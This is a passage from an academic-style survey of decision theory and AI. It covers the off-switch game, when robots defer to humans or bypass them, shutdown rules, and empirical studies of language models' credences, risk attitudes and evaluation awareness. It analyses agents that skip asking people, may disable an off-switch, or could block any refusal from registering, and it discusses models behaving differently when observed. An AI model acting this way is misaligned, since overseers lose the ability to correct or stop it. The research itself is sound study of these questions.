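One could reply that Rob is right not to defer. If it has good reason to think that Alice wants the hotel and that it probably misheard her, booking leaves her better off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who found that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions.

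Neth accepts that this is reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But Russell and his colleagues wanted a robot that people could correct even if its designers had failed to specify what people want. If the robot may misread people, whether it defers depends on its prior about their preferences, and that prior may be just as hard to specify as the preferences themselves.

Suppose the designer's credences about the hotel range from −40 to 60, Rob's range from −10 to 90, and the misreading rate is 5%. Booking is worth 40 and deferring 38.45 by Rob's credences, so Rob books. Booking is worth 10 and deferring 16.7 by the designer's credences. Because Rob is wrong about Alice's tastes, it books without giving her a chance to correct the error.

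Neth rejects the suggestion that designers should make robots certain that people never send misleading signals. A robot with that certainty would be bad at many tasks that require understanding people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. He also doubts that failures to defer would be rare, since people often misrepresent their preferences, and he thinks a single failure could be disastrous. In one of Russell's examples, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough that people would approve, it might not ask them.

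In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic about cases where someone has already asked the robot to stop. A shutdown request is a credible signal that continuing could be disastrous, especially if people can express how worried they are. A robot that cares about human preferences should then consider disaster more likely, and may come to prefer shutdown. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

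The hotel figures partly support him. At a misreading rate of 2%, Rob books after a "no" because the average harm of an unwanted booking is only 5. If that average were above about 8.3, one "no" would stop Rob. A catastrophe would be far worse than that, but it raises the average enough only if Rob's prior gives it enough probability. And in the orange sky example, the robot acts before anyone has made a request.

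### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters about the plan. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a 2025 conference paper. In their version, the human and the AI assistant each observe only part of the state. They share utilities and follow the pair of policies with the highest expected utility.

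For example, an assistant writes code to delete some files from a user's computer. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code is in the legacy or the modern format, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these utilities:

| | legacy code | modern code |
|---|---|---|
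| version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and to approve on version 2.0, where it averages 2. The expected utility is then 1. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the expected utility to 1.75. So the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user whose interests it shares, because she can't tell harmless legacy code from modern code that would crash her computer.

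Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it has observed nothing useful that the human doesn't know. If the human knows nothing useful beyond what the assistant knows, the assistant never needs to defer. However, the assistant doesn't always defer more often as the human learns more.

In a variant of their example, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system, and the code is of type A or type B:

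| | type A | type B |
|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, for an expected utility of 1. If she knows the whole number, it should ask only about type B and run type A without asking, for an expected utility of 4/3. Because the assistant asks only about type B, she knows that any code it asks about is type B. She can then refuse on version 1.0, where type B would do the most damage, and approve on version 1.1. If the assistant asked about both types, she wouldn't know which one she had, and the expected utility would be 7/6.

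Letting the human and the assistant exchange more messages never lowers the expected utility of their best pair of policies, but it can make the assistant defer less. The full version of the paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), gives an extreme example in which giving the assistant one more possible message makes it switch from always deferring to almost never deferring.

If the assistant can report its whole observation, however, it can always defer without loss. In the first example, it only has to say whether the code is legacy or modern. The user then approves exactly the right combinations, and the expected utility rises to 2. Reporting everything is easy when there are two kinds of code, but much harder for an AI system that has read millions of documents its user hasn't. The user also has to understand the report and be able to rely on it.

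These policies maximise the human's utility in the model, but Garber and colleagues argue that the model's utilities may leave out some of what she cares about. In that case, the best policies in the model may be bad ones in reality, and she would want the assistant to defer more than they require.

### Learning preferences from choices

The original game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models where it comes from. The human sends the robot a list of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot estimates her utility function from them and considers a new recipe. It can then make the new recipe, make the best one she already knows, or defer to her.

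The human may also be *boundedly rational*. In one version, she sometimes chooses the worse of two similar options. Whether deferring is best for the robot depends on both of them:

| | robot certain of her utilities | robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| rational human | deferring is never worse | deferring is always best |
| boundedly rational human | deferring is never best | depends on the numbers |

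Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that estimated a range of possible utility functions sometimes deferred to the human, but a robot that used only the most probable function never did. It treated its estimate as certain, so it expected the human's answer to add only mistakes. They conclude that designers shouldn't use models that produce estimates without a measure of uncertainty.

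They also prove that the human has no incentive to lie in this game, because the robot is trying to maximise her utility. This answers part of Neth's worry about misleading signals, but the robot can still mishear an honest person, who may also be wrong about her own preferences. Asking may also reduce the payoff. In the second hotel case, even a perfectly reliable Alice isn't worth consulting if asking her reduces the payoff by more than 0.5.

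The human may be unable to rank two options. Benavoli and colleagues let her answer that she can't choose, in which case deferring to her has two possible values, less a small penalty for the imprecision. A cautious robot defers only if the lower of the two resulting expected values is at least as high as those of its other options, while a more permissive robot defers if the higher one is. If the human is boundedly rational, the robot must again be uncertain to defer reliably.

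*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three researchers, considers what happens if Alice isn't allowed to say that she can't compare two options. People who rate the answers of language models, for instance, usually have to pick one of two. If the two are incomparable, a rater may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and a robot will treat the inconsistency as a mistake. If Alice chose at random, Rob would treat her as having an error rate of 50%, which is above the threshold in both hotel cases. Letting people say that they can't compare the options would avoid this, but the robot would then need a rule for acting on incomplete preferences.

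### Rules that would restore deference

A designer who wants Rob to defer can keep expected utility as the choice rule and improve the information that goes into it. Besides reporting what it knows, Rob could ask Alice again whenever it hears a "no". In the second hotel case, with a misreading rate of 2% and independent errors, booking unless she refuses twice is worth about 40.46, so Rob would rather ask than book at once. But Alice would then have to press the switch twice, and asking again doesn't help if she is deceiving herself.

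A robot may also defer less when it has better information about what the human wants, because it has less to gain by asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot in their game can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision about the switch. If it could learn about them another way, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide for itself.

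Another approach is to change the agent's goals so that its deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about human preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes an agent that learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask. Its designers have to choose rewards that make it ask at the right times. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, and only compares outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time.

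Thorstad argues that Thornley's approach can make agents perform worse. In a simple computer game, an agent can press a button to get more time and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses it, but an agent trained to be neutral about how long the game lasts presses it only about half the time, even if the extra time would let it collect a thousand coins. Thorstad thinks designers should not accept such losses without better evidence that robots would resist shutdown in catastrophic situations.

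Benavoli and colleagues instead propose giving the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, which means that no benefit from any other task can outweigh obeying it. Taken literally, this is a problem for a robot with unclear evidence. If the robot maximises expected utility and gives even a tiny probability to having received the instruction, it has to shut down, because no benefit from continuing could make up for the risk of disobeying.

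The designer can avoid this by making the rule depend on the signal the robot registers, whatever its credence about what the human said. In the second hotel case, with a misreading rate of 2%, a rule that always asks Alice and obeys the registered answer loses about 0.32 by Rob's credences, compared with booking at once. In the first deletion example, always asking loses 0.75 if the assistant can't describe its code. The rule must also require the robot to ask first and to keep the switch working. Otherwise, the robot could comply by making sure that no refusal ever registered.

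## Do present AI systems follow a choice rule of this kind?

As far as researchers have measured, present AI systems follow such a rule only approximately. The strongest language models mostly choose as if they had a single degree of belief close to the probability they state, while smaller models often act against the probabilities they state. It is harder to tell whether a model follows the standard rule, the self-confident rule or a risk-averse one, partly because it is unclear what counts as a degree of belief in such a system.

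### Evidence, credence and choice in a language model

The boiler robot's engineer gave it a belief store and a separate chooser. A language model is not designed with these parts. It is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Given a text, called its *context*, it returns a probability for each word or part of a word that might come next. Software draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. An act, such as a diagnosis or a command to a computer, is text produced by many such steps.

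The context is the closest thing to the model's evidence, and the weights act as a prior because they hold the results of earlier training. The choice rule is then the whole function from contexts to outputs. Credences are harder to identify. The output probabilities are about words, so a high probability for "rain" may only mean that forecasts often mention rain. A credence could instead be a probability written in the model's answer when someone asks for one, a pattern of activity inside the network, or a number that an observer infers from the model's choices.

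Smolin and Wilder (2026) take the last approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They start from the *interpretationist* view, which holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

When a model writes "70%" before it chooses, that number enters its context and becomes part of its evidence for every later step, even if the model had no stored credence of 0.7 before.

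### What training favours

Developers first train a language model to predict text, typically penalising it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. This penalty is strictly proper, so the model does best by giving each continuation a probability equal to the frequency with which it follows that context in the training text. By Schoenfield's reasoning, this amounts to conditioning on having received the context. But the hypotheses are about which text comes next, so the most likely continuation may well be a false sentence.

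Many developers then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the system acts, a person or program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring acts more likely. The aim is a policy π, from histories of observations to acts, with a high expected reward:

J(π) = Σₛ P(*s*) · R(π, *s*)

Here P(*s*) is how often situation *s* comes up in training, and R(π, *s*) is the total reward that π collects in that situation. This is the expected utility of a policy, with training frequencies as the prior and reward as the utility.

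Suppose an engineer trains a network for the robot with the two lamps. Each lamp supplies one number, 1 for lit and 0 for dark. Low pressure gives (1, 0), normal pressure (1, 1) and high pressure (0, 1). With the same payoffs as before, training favours starting the boiler only on (1, 1), for an average reward of 1, compared with −1/3 for the robot that conditionalized on its evidence. The network needs no beliefs about the pressure or its evidence to do better, because its acts can depend on the observations whether or not it represents them as evidence. This is the designer's rule from the earlier comparison of rules by their inputs, with the training distribution as the prior.

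This inference is about the best policy, and training may not find it. The same weights handle every input, so an adjustment that improves the act for one input can worsen it for another. The training score also doesn't depend on how a network handles inputs that never come up, so two networks that differ only on (0, 0), which would mean that both lamps had failed, earn the same reward. Finally, the score may reward something other than what the designer wants.

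Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour as well. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, treat an agent with this penalty as one kind of near-rational chooser. Let *q*₀(*a*) be the earlier probability of act *a*, V(*a*) its expected reward and β the weight of the penalty. For a given input, the best new probability is proportional to

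*q*₀(*a*) · e^(V(*a*)/β)

If the robot's network used to start the boiler 90% of the time on (1, 0) and β is 1, the best network by this standard still starts it about 55% of the time, even though starting loses 2. With β at 0.2, it starts the boiler less than once in 1,000 times. So even perfect training wouldn't produce a network that exactly maximises expected reward.

The training method also affects what an agent learns to do when someone predicts its policy. In counterfactual mugging, a method that ran whole programs many times and kept the one with the highest average reward would select a program that pays. Common methods instead make an act more or less likely according to the reward that follows it in the same episode. The agent acts only after tails, when paying costs it money, so the prize after heads does not reinforce paying. The agent therefore learns to refuse, even though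 refusing gives a lower expected reward.

### The argument from exploitation

Some people think we can ignore such details for advanced systems, because any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximised expected utility. The philosopher Adam Bales reconstructs their argument, which goes back to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It relies on a theorem that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility, and on three premises:

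1. If an agent violates any of the axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be exploitable in this way, because developers and competition will make them competent.
3. Knowing that a system acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three. The axioms are completeness (the agent can compare any two options), transitivity, independence and continuity. Arguments from exploitation support the first three, but not continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid any chance, however small, of some terrible outcome. This may be unwise, but it isn't a sure loss. The agent with a lexically prior shutdown instruction had preferences of this kind.

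Bales disputes the second premise by pointing out that company boards decide by majority vote, which can make their preferences circular, and yet they survive in competitive markets. Someone can exploit circular preferences only by knowing about them and being able to offer the right trades. That person could also cheat a perfectly coherent agent by lying to it. Coherence also takes computation and training effort that could go into other abilities. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to such exploitation probably outweigh its benefits.

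The third premise fails because, if the utility function can be anything, any behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function. For example, an agent might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It may value bananas most at one moment and carrots most at the next, even though its preferences look intransitive.

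Bales still thinks that exploitation will push AI systems towards approximating expected utility maximisers, especially in situations they are likely to face. This weaker claim is plausible, but it leaves open which credences such a system will use. For an agent that doubts its own credences, avoiding exploitation can even be a reason against the standard rule, as in the case of Jane's two losing tickets.

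### Do choices fit stated probabilities?

Researchers who run experiments on real models have to deal with Bales's third objection. In their study of stated beliefs, Yamin and colleagues address it by letting utility depend on the act and outcome but not the evidence. They note that if utility could also depend on the evidence, any pattern of choices would fit some utility function.

They gave 200 cases from each of four medical tasks to GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. In one context, the model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate context, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. If the stated probability contains everything about the patient's condition that the model uses to choose, then among cases with the same stated probability, the model's choice should not help predict who is ill. All 16 combinations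 of model and task failed this test. The table shows how much, on average, knowing the choice as well as the stated probability reduces prediction error. It also shows the number of tasks in which a higher stated probability consistently shifted the model towards choices that are better if the patient is ill.

| | reduction in error | tasks with a consistent shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
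| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The averages for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are uncertain enough that they could be zero. Llama's choices clearly violated the expected pattern on the fever task.

These models' acts therefore contain information that their stated probabilities lack, much as a chooser may use a log that is left out of the belief store. This doesn't require two separate beliefs, because a model's acts would also add information to its reports if it had one belief and reported it with random error.

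Smolin and Wilder allow for such errors. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three questions asked how probable something was, and 13 asked for a decision. For each case, they inferred a single number *z* between 0 and 1 and assumed that

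log odds of acting = α + β · (log odds of *z*), with β > 0

They then inferred *z* from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other. For the strongest models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

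Some decisions came in three equivalent versions, described by a probability threshold, by the costs of errors, or as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder show in detail, came closest to the instructed thresholds in all versions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the question described the act as a bet.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times, then sampled many probability judgments after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So a model's credence depends partly on chance, as well as on its weights and the original evidence. The argument for the self-confident rule was weakest for credences that vary in this way.

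Small models do much worse. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 2 to 12 billion weights on 200 cases. In one of them, a college must decide whether to give a student extra support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, about 9%. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer.

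Adding payoffs to a question also moved the models' stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. This violates the standard rule, which keeps credences and utilities separate. Three of the six models did much better when they reasoned step by step, contradicting their stated probabilities in 5% to 8% of decisions. After Yamin and colleagues trained the models on worked calculations, the same three contradicted themselves less than 2% of the time on familiar kinds of payoff description. On kinds that were absent from training, two of them did worse than before, so learning the rule for some inputs did not ensure that they would follow it for others.

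Updating on evidence is a separate skill from choosing. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), language models that answer without reasoning do not update accurately by Bayes' rule. The stronger ones give mostly coherent probabilities within one conversation, but these often contradict each other across conversations. In the medical study, Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's probability for a condition equalled the weighted average of its probabilities given each possible value of a further fact, such as a patient attribute. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical program. Models that did well on the tests of choice did not necessarily do well on this one.

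### How accurately do models report their own states?

To test self-reports, researchers can change something inside a network and ask the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes *concept injection*, which adds a pattern of activity representing a concept to see whether the model's report reflects it. The models could report accurately, but did so inconsistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered the hidden activity while keeping the visible text the same, and found evidence that the alterations caused the reports. A model can therefore have some access to its own states without reading its own output.

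Other results are less favourable, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. It reports that Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour, and that this model did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But it also reports that when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' word probabilities. *Don't Ask* (2026) found numerical self-ratings unreliable because asking for a rating disturbed the state the model was supposed to rate.

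Models also have trouble describing their own utilities. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the same four models in the same settings as the medical study of stated probabilities. They used each model's diagnoses and probabilities to estimate how much more weight it gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm, then asked the model for its own figure. All the models had trouble describing the weighting that best explained their decisions, and adopting a different one when prompted to.

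None of this measures the doubt that separates the self-confident rule from the standard one. The studies of choice measure how probable the model thinks an illness or a success is, but not how sure it is that this is its probability. An experimenter could ask the model for a credence in one context and offer it bets on what that credence is in a separate one, as with Jane's second bet. In a shared context, the model could read the answer in its own text.

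### Attitudes to risk

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families a series of programming contracts. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The experiment used 512 sequences of nine contracts, and for each contract there was a 50% chance that the model could complete it. Before deciding whether to accept a contract, the model stated its probability of success.

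All the models remained overconfident, even after failing about half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Yet each model's decisions closely followed a threshold in its stated probability of success, so Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' overoptimistic beliefs. The format may have helped, because each model wrote down its probability first and could read it when deciding.

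They calculate each model's utility function from its thresholds. If a model with total profit *w* accepts contracts above probability *p*, it should be indifferent at *p*:

*p* · u(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · u(*w* − 1) = u(*w*)

A threshold of 0.71, for example, means that losing a dollar matters about 2.4 times as much as gaining one. Barkan and colleagues report that utility rose with profit for every model, as rationality requires. But this formula gives a rising utility function for any thresholds between 0 and 1, so the result adds nothing to the finding that the models had thresholds.

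They also found that every model was risk-averse, which in this formula means a threshold above one half. An agent with the risk function r(*p*) = *p*² and no special dislike of losing money would also have a threshold above one half, at about 0.71, so these choices can't be used to distinguish expected utility from risk-weighted expected utility. The models were also instructed to decline any contract they weren't confident of completing, so a high threshold may just be obedience.

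Gambles with three possible outcomes are more informative because expected utility makes stricter predictions about them. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) used such gambles with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice that distorts probabilities, matched Gemma's preferences. The paper tested only one set of parameter values for prospect theory, so others might fit better.

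Two further studies compare models with people. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that two models were more risk-averse than the human participants, and that o1-mini was the closer of the two to the human choices. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gave three tasks to 100 people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. According to its title, only some of the models had consistent risk attitudes.

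### Is this a test?

A language model often cannot tell from its context whether the text comes from a user or from a researcher imitating one. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 90% of tests and 10% of real conversations. If half of all conversations are tests, a conversation containing the phrase is 90% likely to be a test, but if only one in 100 is a test, the likelihood is about 8%. So when tests are rare, a model that is good at recognising typical test material may still have good reason to think it is talking to a real user.

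*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Needham and colleagues that leading models do this better than chance. It also distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition. A model's *compliance gap* is the difference in how often it complies with requests depending on whether it appears to be observed. The paper cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a gap above 1%.

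Models seldom mention the possibility of a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 outputs from each of six open models on prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. Between 93.9% and 99.8% of the outputs contained no sign of awareness, and most of the rest were weak or ambiguous. At most 0.2% of any model's outputs explicitly recognised a test or adapted to one. These figures cover only what a model writes, and a network can respond to a feature of its context without mentioning it, as the trained boiler network responds to the lamps without stating anything about the pressure.

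This limits what the experiments on choice can establish. A model may act differently in contexts that look like tests, and researchers supplied the contracts and medical cases. If it does, its thresholds in those experiments may not be the ones it uses with real patients or real money. The small compliance gaps in most models are some reassurance, but they concern whether a model goes along with requests, not how it weighs probabilities and payoffs.
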